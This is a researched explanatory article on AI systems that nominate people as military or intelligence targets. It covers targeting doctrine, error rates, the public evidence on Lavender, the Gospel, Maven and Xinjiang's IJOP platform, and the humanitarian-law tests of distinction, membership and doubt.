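# AI systems that nominate people as intelligence or military targets: errors, human review and alignment with law and intent

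## How a person becomes a target, and where software enters

Target-nomination systems are programs that search surveillance data for people, buildings or equipment that an armed force or intelligence service may want to act against. Those that nominate people use records such as phone calls, chat groups and changes of address to compute a suspicion score for each person. The score indicates how closely that person resembles a category such as "member of an armed group". Analysts, officers and commanders (the operators) then decide what to do about the people with high scores. A well-known example is Lavender, which the Israeli military has reportedly used in Gaza. Human Rights Watch, a campaign group, described it in September 2024 as a machine-learning tool that rates Gaza's residents. The military has acknowledged only a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources.

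Software that nominates targets is added to a procedure that armed forces had already developed for human staff. Nomination comes early in it, and the harm from a mistaken nomination depends on the steps that follow.

### From a phone record to an approved target

The US military's targeting cycle, published in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), has six phases: the commander sets objectives, staff develop and rank targets, planners match weapons or other means to them, the commander decides and assigns forces, units carry out the mission, and staff assess the result. The cycle in NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) is nearly the same. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016), which a 2018 edition replaced, sets out what a file on a target must contain. All three documents are rules for how staff should work, and practice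 can differ. Aftergood noted in *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy* (2016) that the US standards do not cover the CIA's lethal operations.

Adem, an invented example, repairs phones in a town that an armed group controls. Fighters are among his customers, so his number appears in the call records of dozens of them. An intelligence service is already collecting those records, along with drone footage and informants' reports. An analyst notices his frequent contact with fighters, or a program flags it.

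Once staff see Adem as a potential target, he becomes what the Joint Chiefs of Staff call a "target development nomination", and someone opens an electronic folder on him. The first entries are his name and aliases, an identifying number, a last known location (a country is enough), a code for the function he performs for the adversary, and a statement of his value to it. His function matters most, because US doctrine defines a target as an entity that performs a function for the adversary. Adem's entry might read "communications technician", and everyone who reads the folder later starts from that description.

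Staff then add a physical description to the folder if they have one. If not, they must record enough about his habits, money, accounts and phones to distinguish him from the people around him. A photograph is preferred but not required. They also predict how losing him would affect the group. The standards include a sample folder on "John Doe", the revered figurehead of a group named BadPeople. Its fictional analysts expect his removal to damage morale for a long time but disrupt attacks only slightly.

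The next step is vetting, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff made optional. They reasoned that vetting every target would strain the agencies and take attention away from the hard cases, so a commander can ask for it where the risk of mischaracterising a target is high. Adem's folder could therefore go forward without any analyst outside the command having read it. In the specimen, four intelligence agencies vote on Doe's folder. Two concur, one abstains, and the National Security Agency concurs but requests restrictions because Doe is a useful source of intelligence. The commander does not have to follow their votes. NATO leaves vetting to its member states and has its own intelligence staff check the accuracy of the file, a step it calls quality control.

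Lawyers become involved at validation, when a board or a designated officer checks that the candidate fits the commander's objectives and that action would comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement, the orders governing when a force may fire. A candidate officially becomes a "target" only after passing this check. Validated targets go onto a joint target list, or onto a restricted list if the commander wants to limit what may be done to them. A separate no-strike list holds protected people and places. NATO cautions that calling someone a target does not make it lawful to attack that person, and it requires a legal assessment before any engagement.

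Units then select from the lists the targets they want dealt with in a given period and submit them to the commander, who approves a single ranked list. (US doctrine also calls this step nomination, but software that proposes people from surveillance data is used at the earlier step, before anyone has approved anything.) Planners choose the means and estimate the harm to bystanders. When the target was a person, the 2016 standards did not require a formal estimate of collateral damage, though staff in the field often made one before a strike.

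Before acting, the force needs what NATO calls positive identification: reasonable certainty that it has found a valid military objective, in both function and location. A drone crew can confirm that the man at the workbench is Adem, but they cannot learn from watching him mend phones whether he works for the group or only has its members as customers. If the original entry was wrong, a strike carried out as planned will still kill the wrong man.

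Assessment is the last step in the targeting cycle. Staff check whether the action had the effect the commander wanted, and NATO adds a mechanism for tracking civilian casualties. Damage reports alone cannot establish whether the information in the dead man's target folder was correct.

Forces use a compressed version of this deliberate process, called dynamic targeting, for targets that turn up during current operations, usually within a 24-hour window. The same general standards apply, but the file may hold less detail. The 2016 standards also acknowledged that in a crisis forces may engage people or things that have not met the standards for a full folder or passed vetting.

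### Watched, detained or attacked

An intelligence target is someone whom a service wants to watch, put on a list, question or detain, while a military target is someone whom a force may attack. A person can be both, and the same folder can serve either purpose. In the John Doe specimen, the analysts note that his capture would probably reveal a good deal about the group's logistics and plans, while his loss would somewhat reduce intelligence collection in the short term. Officials weigh these effects before deciding whether to strike him, seize him or leave him alone.

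If a service wrongly chooses Adem for surveillance, he loses privacy and the analysts lose time. He may never find out. If he is detained, he loses his liberty and perhaps his livelihood, and being on a list can affect him for years, but he can still explain about the phones and be released. An attack gives him no such chance, and it may also kill anyone in the shop with him. Human Rights Watch warns that a machine's "terrorist" label may expose a person to arrest or lethal attack without the evidence that international law requires for criminal wrongdoing.

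Missing a real member is also dangerous, since that person may go on to kill, so a service choosing whom to watch can reasonably include many people who turn out not to be members. A list on which most names are wrong may still help analysts decide where to look next, but using it to decide whom to bomb would be indefensible. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) argues that a program that only processes intelligence and one that nominates targets can make the same mistakes at the same rate, and that the difference in gravity comes entirely from how the output is used. A list can therefore become dangerous when a different office starts using it, even if the software hasn't changed.

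### People, buildings and vehicles

US and NATO doctrine sort targets into five types: facilities, individuals, virtual entities such as websites, equipment and organisations. The US standards that Aftergood quotes include a mobile radar and the chief accountant of a terrorist group among their examples, which pose very different problems for a program trying to find them.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff note that a target's physical characteristics can generally be detected by the senses or by sensors, but its functional characteristics are often hard to discern. When an image classifier marks a vehicle as a tank, an analyst can look at the picture and disagree. Membership of an armed group isn't visible, so software that nominates people has to infer it from traces such as contacts and movements. An analyst who doubts the inference often has only the same traces to check it against.

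Responsibility for records also differed under the 2016 standards. A designated intelligence producer was responsible for the basic record of a facility, while whoever created an individual's record was responsible for it. That arrangement is weak for individuals, the type of target whose function is hardest to observe.

Nominating a building can also depend on judgments about people. Alongside Lavender, the Israeli military reportedly uses a system called the Gospel that lists structures. According to Human Rights Watch, its reported categories include the family homes of suspected militants. If a program nominates a house because of who lives there, any mistake about the resident carries over to the nomination.

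### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Systems that nominate targets are a type of decision-support system, software that informs or recommends while a human formally decides. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, list six functions of AI-enabled decision-support systems. These systems take in many kinds of data, generate information suited to each user, let users build their own displays, automate steps in carrying out a decision, share information with other users, and connect directly to existing military systems. Nominating a person falls under the second function, but one product may cover much of the targeting process. For example, the Maven Smart System, which the US military uses for targeting, sends target details and fire orders to artillery units once a human has approved them.

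Software appeals to militaries because it speeds up targeting. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that in 2022 a US Army corps using Maven did with 20 people the targeting work that had taken 2,000 in Iraq in 2003. This comparison covers staffing and doesn't show how many of the targets were correct. Software can also prevent some errors. Planners have long kept target lists in spreadsheets, and someone working from an old copy may strike a place that colleagues have since moved to the no-strike list. A shared, current list removes that danger. But Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco also warn that staff may check less because they believe the system has already checked everything.

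An autonomous weapon, by contrast, selects and engages targets without human input at the time. Simple ones, such as missiles that home in on radar, have existed for decades. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty banning autonomous weapons, accepts that the Israeli tools are not in this category, because a person separately decides to attack and carries out the attack.

A single human decision separates the two classes, and people disagree about how much it matters. Wood and colleagues think that nominating systems, more than autonomous weapons, let people hand over the choice of who might die while formally keeping it. Human Rights Watch sees similar dangers in both, since operators may trust outputs that they cannot check. Yet the decision gives an officer a chance to refuse. In Adem's case, how much that chance helps depends on whether the officer has time to open the folder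 and whether anything in it could show that Adem is a repairman.

### Counting right and wrong nominations

Suppose a program screens 1,000 people in Adem's town, 20 of whom belong to the armed group (these numbers are invented). It nominates everyone whose suspicion score exceeds a chosen threshold.

| | Belongs to the group | Does not belong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominated | 15 | 35 | 50 |
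| Not nominated | 5 | 945 | 950 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The 35 people in the top row who do not belong, including Adem, are false positives. The 5 members whom the program missed are false negatives. Precision is the share of nominated people who belong, here 15 out of 50, or 30%. Recall is the share of real members whom the program found, here 15 out of 20, or 75%. The base rate is the share of members in the whole screened population, here 20 in 1,000, or 2%. When the base rate is low, false positives can outnumber correct nominations even if the program wrongly nominates only a small share of outsiders, a consequence of Bayes' rule in probability theory.

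Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for the other. If the operators raise it until the program nominates only 12 people, 9 of them members, precision rises to 75% and recall falls to 45%. The list still includes 3 outsiders and now misses 11 members. The right setting depends on whether the next step is a wiretap or a missile, and people have to choose it. Israeli officers reportedly set Lavender's threshold themselves. The table also assumes that somebody knows the true status of all 1,000 residents, but nobody has that information in a war.

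### What alignment means for a nomination

In AI research, alignment usually means that a system does what the people responsible for it intend. A stricter definition is more useful for target nomination. Under it, a system is aligned when its nominations match those its operators would endorse if they knew the facts and kept to their legal duties. The facts matter because an officer can sincerely approve Adem's nomination but would withdraw the approval on learning that the fighters are his customers. The law matters because a commander might ask for every man of fighting age in the town. A program that produced exactly that list would do what the commander intended but still be misaligned, since age and sex do not make anyone a lawful target. NATO's definition of validation includes similar checks on the commander's intent, compliance with international law, and the accuracy and credibility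 of the sources. High precision does not guarantee alignment either. If the developers counted the group's cooks and clerks as members, the program might find cooks and clerks very reliably, but whether a law-abiding operator could endorse those nominations would depend on how the law defines who may be attacked.

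## Systems reported in use and the evidence for them

Judging whether a law-abiding operator would endorse a system's nominations requires knowing what the system does, which outsiders mostly learn from journalists, leaks and the operators' own publicity. The fullest public accounts cover three Israeli programs, the American Maven platform and a Chinese police platform in Xinjiang.

### The Gospel

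The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) has itself publicised the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), a program that suggests structures to attack and was first used in operations in 2021. In 2019 the IDF had created a Targets Administrative Division, with hundreds of officers and soldiers, to produce targets faster with the help of AI. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in a 2023 interview that "this machine" had generated 100 new targets a day during the 2021 fighting in Gaza, where staff had at times produced 50 a year. He may have meant the whole division, so his figure may include targets produced by its staff as well as by the software.

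In November 2023, the Israeli-Palestinian +972 Magazine and its partner Local Call published *‘A mass assassination factory’*, the first detailed outside account. Seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence told the magazine anonymously that the targets the Gospel recommends include the family homes of suspected junior members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. One who had worked in the new division compared it to a factory and said that superiors judged staff by how many targets they produced and that nobody had time to look into a target in depth.

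The military's description of the Gospel has changed. On 2 November 2023 its spokesperson said the system allowed automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace". The next month, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023), the military said the Gospel had helped it quickly identify enemy combatants and equipment while reducing civilian casualties. The IDF's statement *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* (2024), first issued in June 2024 and last updated on 19 October 2026, describes a more modest role. It says that the Gospel only suggests physical objects that an analyst might look into, that the analyst must independently examine the basis for the suggestion, and that an authorised officer must approve the result.

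The two descriptions are compatible if "targets" in 2023 loosely meant suggestions. But the military emphasized speed when it was advertising the system, and emphasized the analyst's role after critics accused the system of choosing whom to kill. Neither description includes how many suggestions analysts reject.

The pace of bombing rose. The military said it had attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war that began in October 2023, or about 430 a day. In the 2021 operation it attacked 1,500 in 11 days, or about 136 a day. These totals cover targets from every source, so they cannot show what share the Gospel supplied.

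### Lavender

Almost everything specific about Lavender's wartime use comes from one investigation, Abraham's *‘Lavender’* (2024), published by +972 Magazine and Local Call. Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war and worked directly with AI that generated targets. They described a program that sifts surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gives nearly every person a rating from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to be a militant.

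By their account, a change of policy created the demand for the software. In earlier wars, the military used the term "human target" only for senior operatives, and an officer had to cross-check evidence of each one's role and find out where he lived. After the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, the army decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a human target, whatever his rank. Staff had done this work for a few dozen commanders but could not do it for tens of thousands of men, many of whom Israel had never routinely tracked. About two weeks into the war, after staff had checked a sample and judged Lavender 90 per cent accurate, the army reportedly let officers adopt Lavender's lists in full.

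The best-known number from the investigation is 37,000, the count of Palestinians whom Lavender had marked as suspected militants. Four of the six officers gave this figure. One of them, a senior officer whom Abraham calls B., described it as a peak and said the total changed whenever the army moved its threshold for a "Hamas operative". The figure therefore counts the people above the threshold at one time and does not show how many of them the army attacked. +972 Magazine had earlier cited an Israeli estimate of about 30,000 Hamas members in Gaza, and adding Islamic Jihad's members brings that estimate close to 37,000. This is what one would expect if the army set the threshold to match its estimate of the two groups' membership, but Lavender could still have misidentified many of the people on the list.

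Some of the evidence comes from a book and a lecture rather than from anonymous officers. In 2021 the commander of Unit 8200, the military's signals intelligence unit, published a book under the name "Brigadier General Y.S." that explains how to build a "target machine" to overcome the human "bottleneck" in finding and approving targets. In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, the head of the unit's data science and AI centre, "Col. Yoav", described a working system that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. He said it had helped identify commanders of Hamas missile squads in May 2021. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, adding that people make the decisions. Abraham obtained footage of the lecture and its slides.

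The book does not name Lavender, and Human Rights Watch concluded only that the lecture was about either Lavender or another tool built on the same technology. The dates also leave some doubt, because Yoav's system was in use in 2021, while Abraham reports that the military developed Lavender to create human targets in the current war. The military may have expanded an older tool, or it may have had two separate tools.

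An IDF spokesperson denied to +972 Magazine that a kill list existed and called the tools "auxiliary". The IDF went further in a reply to the *Guardian*, denying that it uses any AI to identify members of terrorist groups or predict who is one, and describing Lavender as "simply a database". This second denial is hard to reconcile with a lecture in which a senior IDF officer described a system for finding dangerous people.

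In its longer statement, as updated in October 2026, the IDF calls Lavender a "general-purpose database" that organises and connects information about operatives. It does not repeat the denial about prediction. It denies that its tools select targets autonomously and says that no one can ever be treated as a target solely because he is in the database. The six officers, however, did not allege full autonomy; they said people approved the machine's choices after a check of about 20 seconds. That practice is compatible with a rule against relying on Lavender alone if the brief check counted as the analyst's contribution.

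Elliott, in *Expedient or Reckless?*, similarly reconciles the accounts by suggesting that the military correctly describes what the tools were designed to do, while the officers describe how they were used. He also notes that the military did not explicitly deny the 20-second check. In a reply beneath the article, a former military lawyer named Cox objected that unnamed sources may be biased or poorly informed. He thought it equally reasonable to infer that the military had used technology to improve its targeting and comply with the law. *Beyond The Headlines*, a legal commentary, also argues that much of the criticism misunderstands how armed forces work, but notes that Israeli officials have acknowledged using AI for targeting support.

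Elliott's reading fits more of the record than either side's position alone, but it remains a hypothesis about practice, supported mainly by the six officers. The dispute continued in November 2026, when Ben Daniel (2026) argued in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* that AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions.

### Where's Daddy? and other Israeli tools

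Where's Daddy? finds people the military has already marked. According to Abraham's sources, it is one of several programs that track thousands of people at once, detect when they are at home and alert a targeting officer, who marks the house for bombing. At first the army entered several thousand people into the system, including members of Hamas's elite Nukhba force and anyone who had crossed into Israel on 7 October. One officer said the army later entered everyone Lavender had marked. Another recalled adding about 1,200 people on his own initiative because the number of attacks had dropped.

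The investigation's most serious allegation depends on this link between programs. A man's rating, which might otherwise have led an analyst to read a file, allegedly put him on a list that triggered an alarm when he, or at least his phone, reached his family's home.

Human Rights Watch confirmed that the Israeli military uses a tool with this function, but could not confirm any other technical detail. It also could not document when and where the military used the Israeli tools, or what other intelligence the military used with them. The IDF's long statement does not mention Where's Daddy?, though it discusses the Gospel and Lavender. In its reply to the *Guardian*, the IDF outright rejected the claim of "any policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes", which denies the alleged policy but not the program.

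Separate interviews with intelligence veterans, reported in a September 2024 London Review of Books article, support the claim that the military used all three programs widely in Gaza. A reservist whom the article calls David had joined a unit that only watched people. When the war began, its commander turned it into a targeting unit, which required no new software. People under surveillance, many of whom had no part in Hamas's military operations, came to be seen as viable targets.

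Another veteran, Alon, worked as an analyst on the West Bank in the late 2010s. He used tools that mined social media and telecommunications to rank civilians, many of them minors, by their potential to carry out a "lone wolf" attack. If his account is right, Israeli intelligence was ranking individuals by predicted danger years before the war in Gaza.

### Project Maven and the Maven Smart System

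The US Department of Defense talks far more freely about its system, Project Maven. The project began in April 2017 as an attempt to analyze drone video with software, because the military was recording far more of it than analysts could view. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over as the main contractor. According to an article in Lawfare, Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* recounts that special operators in Somalia found the software useless in its first field trial and disconnected it. They later found that it could sometimes help by detecting people and vehicles.

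"Detecting a person" in this sense means finding a human shape in an image. Detection alone does not establish who the person is, let alone whether he belongs to an armed group.

The Maven Smart System grew out of the project. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, is the most detailed public description. It relies on Manson's book, press reports, official presentations, and Palantir's demonstrations and unpublished documents. The version used by US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Computer-vision models search live drone or satellite video and draw a yellow box around each possible target. A user can select a box, compare the available aircraft or weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack and watch the result, all on one screen.

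The performance figures measure speed and staffing. CSIS traces the comparison of 20 staff with 2,000 to exercises in 2023 and 2024, so the smaller team matched the wartime cell only under exercise conditions. CSIS also reports that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, ten times what had been possible before. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, told a conference that Maven had helped to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. Another official at the conference said the number of users had doubled since January, to over 100,000. Allies are also buying Maven, including Poland, which signed a contract in November (Adamowski, 2026, *Poland picks Palantir's Maven to power military decision-making with AI*).

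"Helped to strike" could mean that Maven found a target, matched a weapon to one that analysts had chosen long before, or merely passed on the order. The public totals do not separate these contributions or distinguish people from radars and buildings. CSIS also writes that the platform can speed up decisions without reducing analytical rigour, but it gives no measure of it, such as the rate of wrong identifications before and after Maven.

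Very little is publicly known about whether Maven nominates individuals. The demonstrations that CSIS describes feature objects in imagery, and the six basic capabilities in Palantir's documents include target management and computer-vision detection but not scoring people. Some details suggest that it might nominate individuals. Maven can combine sources that include intercepted signals and documents, which often concern named people. Manson's interviewer for the Carnegie Endowment also described a shift from classifying objects to looking at live video and identifying "a potential hostile actor or a potential civilian". Such a judgment would concern a person's status, though not necessarily their name.

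None of this is evidence that Maven ranks people in a population by how suspicious they seem, as Lavender reportedly does. But secrecy makes the lack of evidence less informative, and US intelligence has built such a program before. Slides leaked by Edward Snowden describe SKYNET, which scored phone users in Pakistan by how closely they resembled terrorist couriers.

### The Integrated Joint Operations Platform

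Police in Xinjiang, a region of north-western China that is home to the mostly Muslim Uyghurs, use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform to pick out people for investigation, who then face questioning or detention. Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the platform's mobile app, had it reverse-engineered, and published the results in *China's Algorithms of Repression* in 2019. Officers use the app to enter personal details and report anything suspicious, and it sends them instructions to investigate people the platform has flagged. The grounds for suspicion included using a phone registered to someone else, consuming an unusual amount of electricity and leaving one's home area without permission.

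In November 2019 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published leaked government papers as the *China Cables*. According to one bulletin, the platform flagged 24,412 "suspicious persons" in southern Xinjiang during one week in June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", the official name for the internment camps, and placed 706 in criminal detention, so about two-thirds of those flagged were detained.

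In 2020 Human Rights Watch analysed another leaked document, a list of more than 2,000 detainees from Xinjiang's Aksu prefecture whom the platform had flagged. It concluded that the authorities had detained the vast majority for lawful, non-violent behaviour. The Chinese government describes the camps as vocational centres that prevent terrorism, and its embassy in London dismissed the *China Cables* as fabricated.

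The bulletin records how many people a system nominated and what officials then did to them. Nothing comparable is public for Lavender or Maven. The bulletin does not record how many of the 24,412 had planned or done anything violent, so the system's precision cannot be calculated from it. But human review let two-thirds of the nominations through to detention within a week. Either the nominations were very good or the review barely filtered them, and the grounds found in the app make the first explanation hard to believe.

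### How far the evidence reaches

The claims about these systems differ widely in how well the public record supports them.

| Claim | Main public evidence | Operator's position | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Gospel suggests structures to attack | Military statements and anonymous sources | Agrees, and stresses the analyst's review | Strong |
| Israel built a tool that ranks people by likeness to known militants | A senior officer's lecture and slides | Told the *Guardian* that it uses no AI to predict who is a terrorist | Strong |
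| Lavender is that tool or a close relative | Anonymous officers and Human Rights Watch | Calls Lavender a database | Moderate |
| Lavender marked up to 37,000 people | Four anonymous officers | Denies that a kill list exists | Moderate |
| A program alerts officers when a marked person comes home | Anonymous officers and Human Rights Watch | Leaves it out of its long statement | Fairly strong |
| Maven ranks named people by suspicion | None | No known public statement | Unknown |
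| The Xinjiang platform flagged 24,412 people in a week | A leaked official bulletin | Calls the leak fabricated | Strong |

Leaked slides and internal papers are most useful for showing that a system exists and how it was designed, because their writers were not responding to an accusation. Yoav, a senior officer, described a ranking system with an adjustable threshold in a lecture before the war made the subject controversial. He had reason to make the system sound impressive, and a lecture from early 2023 can't show how officers behaved that October. The Xinjiang bulletin also records results, because officials wrote it to manage detentions. Any leaked document has to be authenticated.

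Only people who were present can describe how the systems are used in practice, and in Gaza they have spoken anonymously. The officers Abraham interviewed are credible partly because some of them defended the system. B., for example, trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. The account of adding 1,200 names is also credible because the man who gave it was describing his own conduct, which he called, in retrospect, a serious decision.

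But their accounts of timing do not fully agree. Abraham's sources place the wholesale approval of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war. One officer, E., said the mass bombing of junior militants happened only in the first week or two, while another said the tracking list grew to include everyone a few weeks later, when ground troops entered Gaza. The officers may have served in different units at different times. Their testimony is good evidence that some officers approved targets with minimal checks, but it does not reliably establish how long this lasted or how many strikes it covered. The London Review of Books interviews add less support than a fully independent discovery would, because the interviewer already knew of the +972 report and some of the veterans had left the military a decade before.

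Official statements are most useful as evidence when they concede something or set out a rule that others can later test. The IDF's procedures set out such rules, although publishing a rule does not prove that anyone followed it. Official numbers also need care. Elliott cites an Israeli air force count of 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours of the war, or 36 an hour, and argues that lawyers could not have reviewed them properly. +972 Magazine cites the military spokesperson's total of 2,687 for the first five days. These counts conflict unless they define a target differently. Either count suggests haste, but both cover a period before the reported approval of Lavender's lists, so neither can show what Lavender contributed.

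Contractor demonstrations are the weakest evidence of how these systems perform and are used in war. They show that an interface can perform a task on material the company has chosen. CSIS notes that one Palantir demonstration from 2023 illustrated features the company was still planning. Demonstrations do not show how often the system marks the wrong vehicle or which functions a particular unit has switched on.

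*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that outsiders cannot fully judge the reported claims unless the military gives them access to its systems. For Lavender, they could judge much of what is reported from a few records: the threshold in force each day, the people who scored above it, how long each analyst kept a file open, and what other intelligence the analyst consulted before approving it.

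## The legal test a nomination must meet

To judge whether Lavender's nominations were right, someone would have to compare them with the legal definition of who loses protection from attack, even with complete records of its scores and the checks that followed. That definition comes from international humanitarian law (the laws of war) and is narrower than the everyday vocabulary of targeting. Human Rights Watch points out, for example, that neither this body of law nor human rights law defines "terrorist".

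### Whom an army may attack

The basic rule is the principle of distinction. Under Article 48 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, the parties to a conflict must always distinguish civilians from combatants and direct their operations only against military objectives. By June 2025, 175 states had ratified the treaty (Wikipedia, *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*). The United States signed but never ratified it, and Israel has not signed it. Distinction still binds both countries because it is also customary law, which states must follow whether or not they have joined a treaty. The International Court of Justice has called it a "cardinal principle" (Andersin, 2025, *The Use of the 'Lavender' in Gaza and the Law of Targeting*).

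Members of the enemy's armed forces, or of an organised armed group fighting for a non-state party, have no protection from direct attack while they remain members. Everyone else is a civilian. Under Article 51(3), civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities.

No treaty defines direct participation. The ICRC (the International Committee of the Red Cross) tried to fill the gap with its 2009 *Interpretive Guidance*, a set of recommendations that do not bind states. It treats direct participation as a specific act, which must meet three conditions:

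- The act is likely to harm a party's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy people or things that the law protects.
- The harm follows directly from the act, or from a coordinated operation of which the act is an integral part.
- The person designed the act to support one party by harming another. Ordinary crime fails this condition, and so does fighting off soldiers who have come to loot.

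Under the second condition, loading bombs onto an aircraft for an attack counts as direct participation, even if the crew will fly the next day and choose the target in the air. Driving the same bombs from a factory to a depot for some future use does not count, and neither does buying, smuggling or hiding weapons in general. A program with data only on contacts and movements would have trouble telling these acts apart, since a van leaves the same location trace whether its cargo is for an ambush that night or for storage.

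A civilian who takes part in an attack loses protection only temporarily, from when he begins preparing for the operation until he has, for example, hidden his weapon and returned to other activities. Lawyers call this the "revolving door", since a person can fight on several occasions and be protected from attack in between. The ICRC regards it as a deliberate part of the law, because even repeated participation does not reliably predict what a civilian will do next. On this view, a score that forecasts future violence cannot justify attacking a civilian, however accurate it is.

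Israel's High Court took a wider view in a 2006 judgment that the ICRC quotes. The court classed members of independent Palestinian armed groups as civilians, but held that someone who has made such a group his "home" and commits a "chain of hostilities" loses immunity from attack for the whole chain, because his rest between attacks is preparation for the next one. Even this test requires hostile acts, and a record of phone calls to suspected militants does not establish them.

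### Who counts as a member

States formally enlist their soldiers, put them in uniform and later discharge them, so a soldier's status doesn't depend on his duties. An army cook is as lawful a target as a rifleman. Armed groups rarely have such formal membership. People join them by choice, under pressure or through family and clan, and many others help without joining.

The ICRC proposes that a person counts as a member of these groups only if he has a "continuous combat function", meaning a lasting role that involves preparing, carrying out or commanding hostile acts. A recruit whom the group has trained and equipped to fight qualifies even before his first battle. Recruiters, financiers and propagandists do not qualify, and neither do people who make, smuggle or maintain weapons and equipment outside specific operations. The ICRC also separates the armed wing from the rest of the movement,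 including its political and humanitarian branches.

The US Department of Defense and several other states use a broader test, under which every member of the armed group is a lawful target, whatever his job. *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (Schmitt and Schauss, 2019) takes the same view but exempts medical and religious personnel. *Totality of the Circumstances* (Krebsbach, 2017) contrasts the ICRC's position with that of the United States.

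The disagreement could decide what happens to Adem, the invented phone repairman whose folder reads "communications technician". Suppose the entry is correct and he works for the group, maintaining its phones. Under the ICRC's test he is still a civilian, unless he prepares equipment for a particular operation. Under the broader test he is a member, and an army may bomb him even while he sleeps. If the fighters are only his customers, he is a civilian under both tests.

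Critics object that the ICRC's test favors irregular forces, since it protects an insurgent cook but not a conscript cook in the opposing army. The objection has merit on grounds of fairness, but uniforms and enlistment papers make the conscript easy to identify, while nothing comparable distinguishes the insurgent cook from a civilian who sells the group bread. The ICRC's narrower test gives some protection against mistaking that civilian for a member of the group. It also requires evidence of what a person does, which is much harder to collect than evidence of whom they know.

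The IDF's written procedure appears to follow the broader test. It allows strikes on people identified as members of an organised armed group, "like Hamas's military wing", and on those who directly participate in hostilities. The published summary does not mention a member's function. This rule would cover the reported wartime decision to target the wing's junior members as well as its commanders, but not a decision to attack everyone affiliated with Hamas, because Hamas also has political and civilian branches.

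### Doubt and the duty to check

Under Article 50(1) of the Protocol, if an attacker is unsure whether someone is a civilian, "that person shall be considered to be a civilian." The burden therefore lies with the attacker, and Adem does not have to show that he is a repairman. Human Rights Watch argues that mass scoring reverses this burden by creating presumptions of suspicion about people whom the law presumes to be civilians.

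Article 57 adds duties of precaution. As quoted by Queguiner in the ICRC's journal, it requires those who plan or decide upon an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" the target. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective. What is feasible varies. A patrol under fire may have seconds, while a staff that has kept a man on a list for two weeks has had time to look for evidence that it is wrong about him.

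The duty covers a person's status as well as his identity. In a post for Articles of War's *Military Use of Biometrics Series*, Andersin stresses that facial recognition can at best establish who someone is, not whether the law protects him from attack. She also cites reports that the check on some of Lavender's nominations consisted only of confirming that the target was a man, and argues that such a check can never satisfy the principle of distinction.

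American policy on doubt about whether a person is a civilian changed in 2023. The first edition of the Pentagon's Law of War Manual, in 2015, stated that customary law contains no presumption of civilian status, according to a commentary in *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, a series on the West Point law blog Articles of War. Another post on the blog quotes the Manual's earlier reasoning that fighters might exploit such a presumption by hiding among civilians, and so increase the danger to civilians.

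The revision of 31 July 2023 reversed this position. Commanders must now presume that people are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. The revision also added a section on feasible precautions to verify targets, according to the Pentagon's announcement, which appears in Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual*.

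Voss (2023), in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War*, called the legal changes significant but thought they created confusion about implementation. A former military legal adviser complained on Articles of War that some doubt almost always exists in targeting, so lawyers cannot apply a presumption without knowing how much certainty overcomes it. He said every military practitioner he had spoken to disliked the change. Others replied that US forces already worked this way, which he disputed.

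A presumption also works only if people enforce it. Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) accuses Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth of weakening safeguards by replacing the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force and abolishing teams that worked to limit civilian harm. In 2025 he also confirmed a directive that, according to The Hill, widened the range of people US forces may strike beyond the senior leaders of terrorist groups. Such directives can relax only the limits that a government has imposed on itself, so they cannot make a civilian a lawful target.

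### How certain an attacker must be

The law does not express the required certainty as a percentage. Schmitt and Schauss trace this to the 1974–77 conference that drafted the Protocol. Some delegates wanted a sharper rule that soldiers could understand. Belgium and Britain proposed that the presumption hold until there were reasonable grounds to suppose that a person was about to commit a hostile act. The conference rejected this and other amendments and left the meaning of "doubt" unsettled.

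Governments have since set the threshold in words rather than numbers. Britain requires a person to be treated as a civilian only when there is "substantial doubt", and adds that this rule does not override a commander's duty to protect his troops. US forces in Iraq and Afghanistan required "reasonable certainty". In 2013 the White House required "near certainty" for counterterrorism strikes away from active battlefields, a policy stricter than the law. The ICRC asks for as much certainty as the circumstances reasonably allow, given the intelligence available, the urgency and the harm a mistake would do.

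Scholars widely agree about the extremes but disagree about the large range between them. A rule against attacking when there is any doubt at all would forbid most of what armies have always done. At the other extreme, even the older US Manual ruled out attacks based on "merely hypothetical or speculative considerations".

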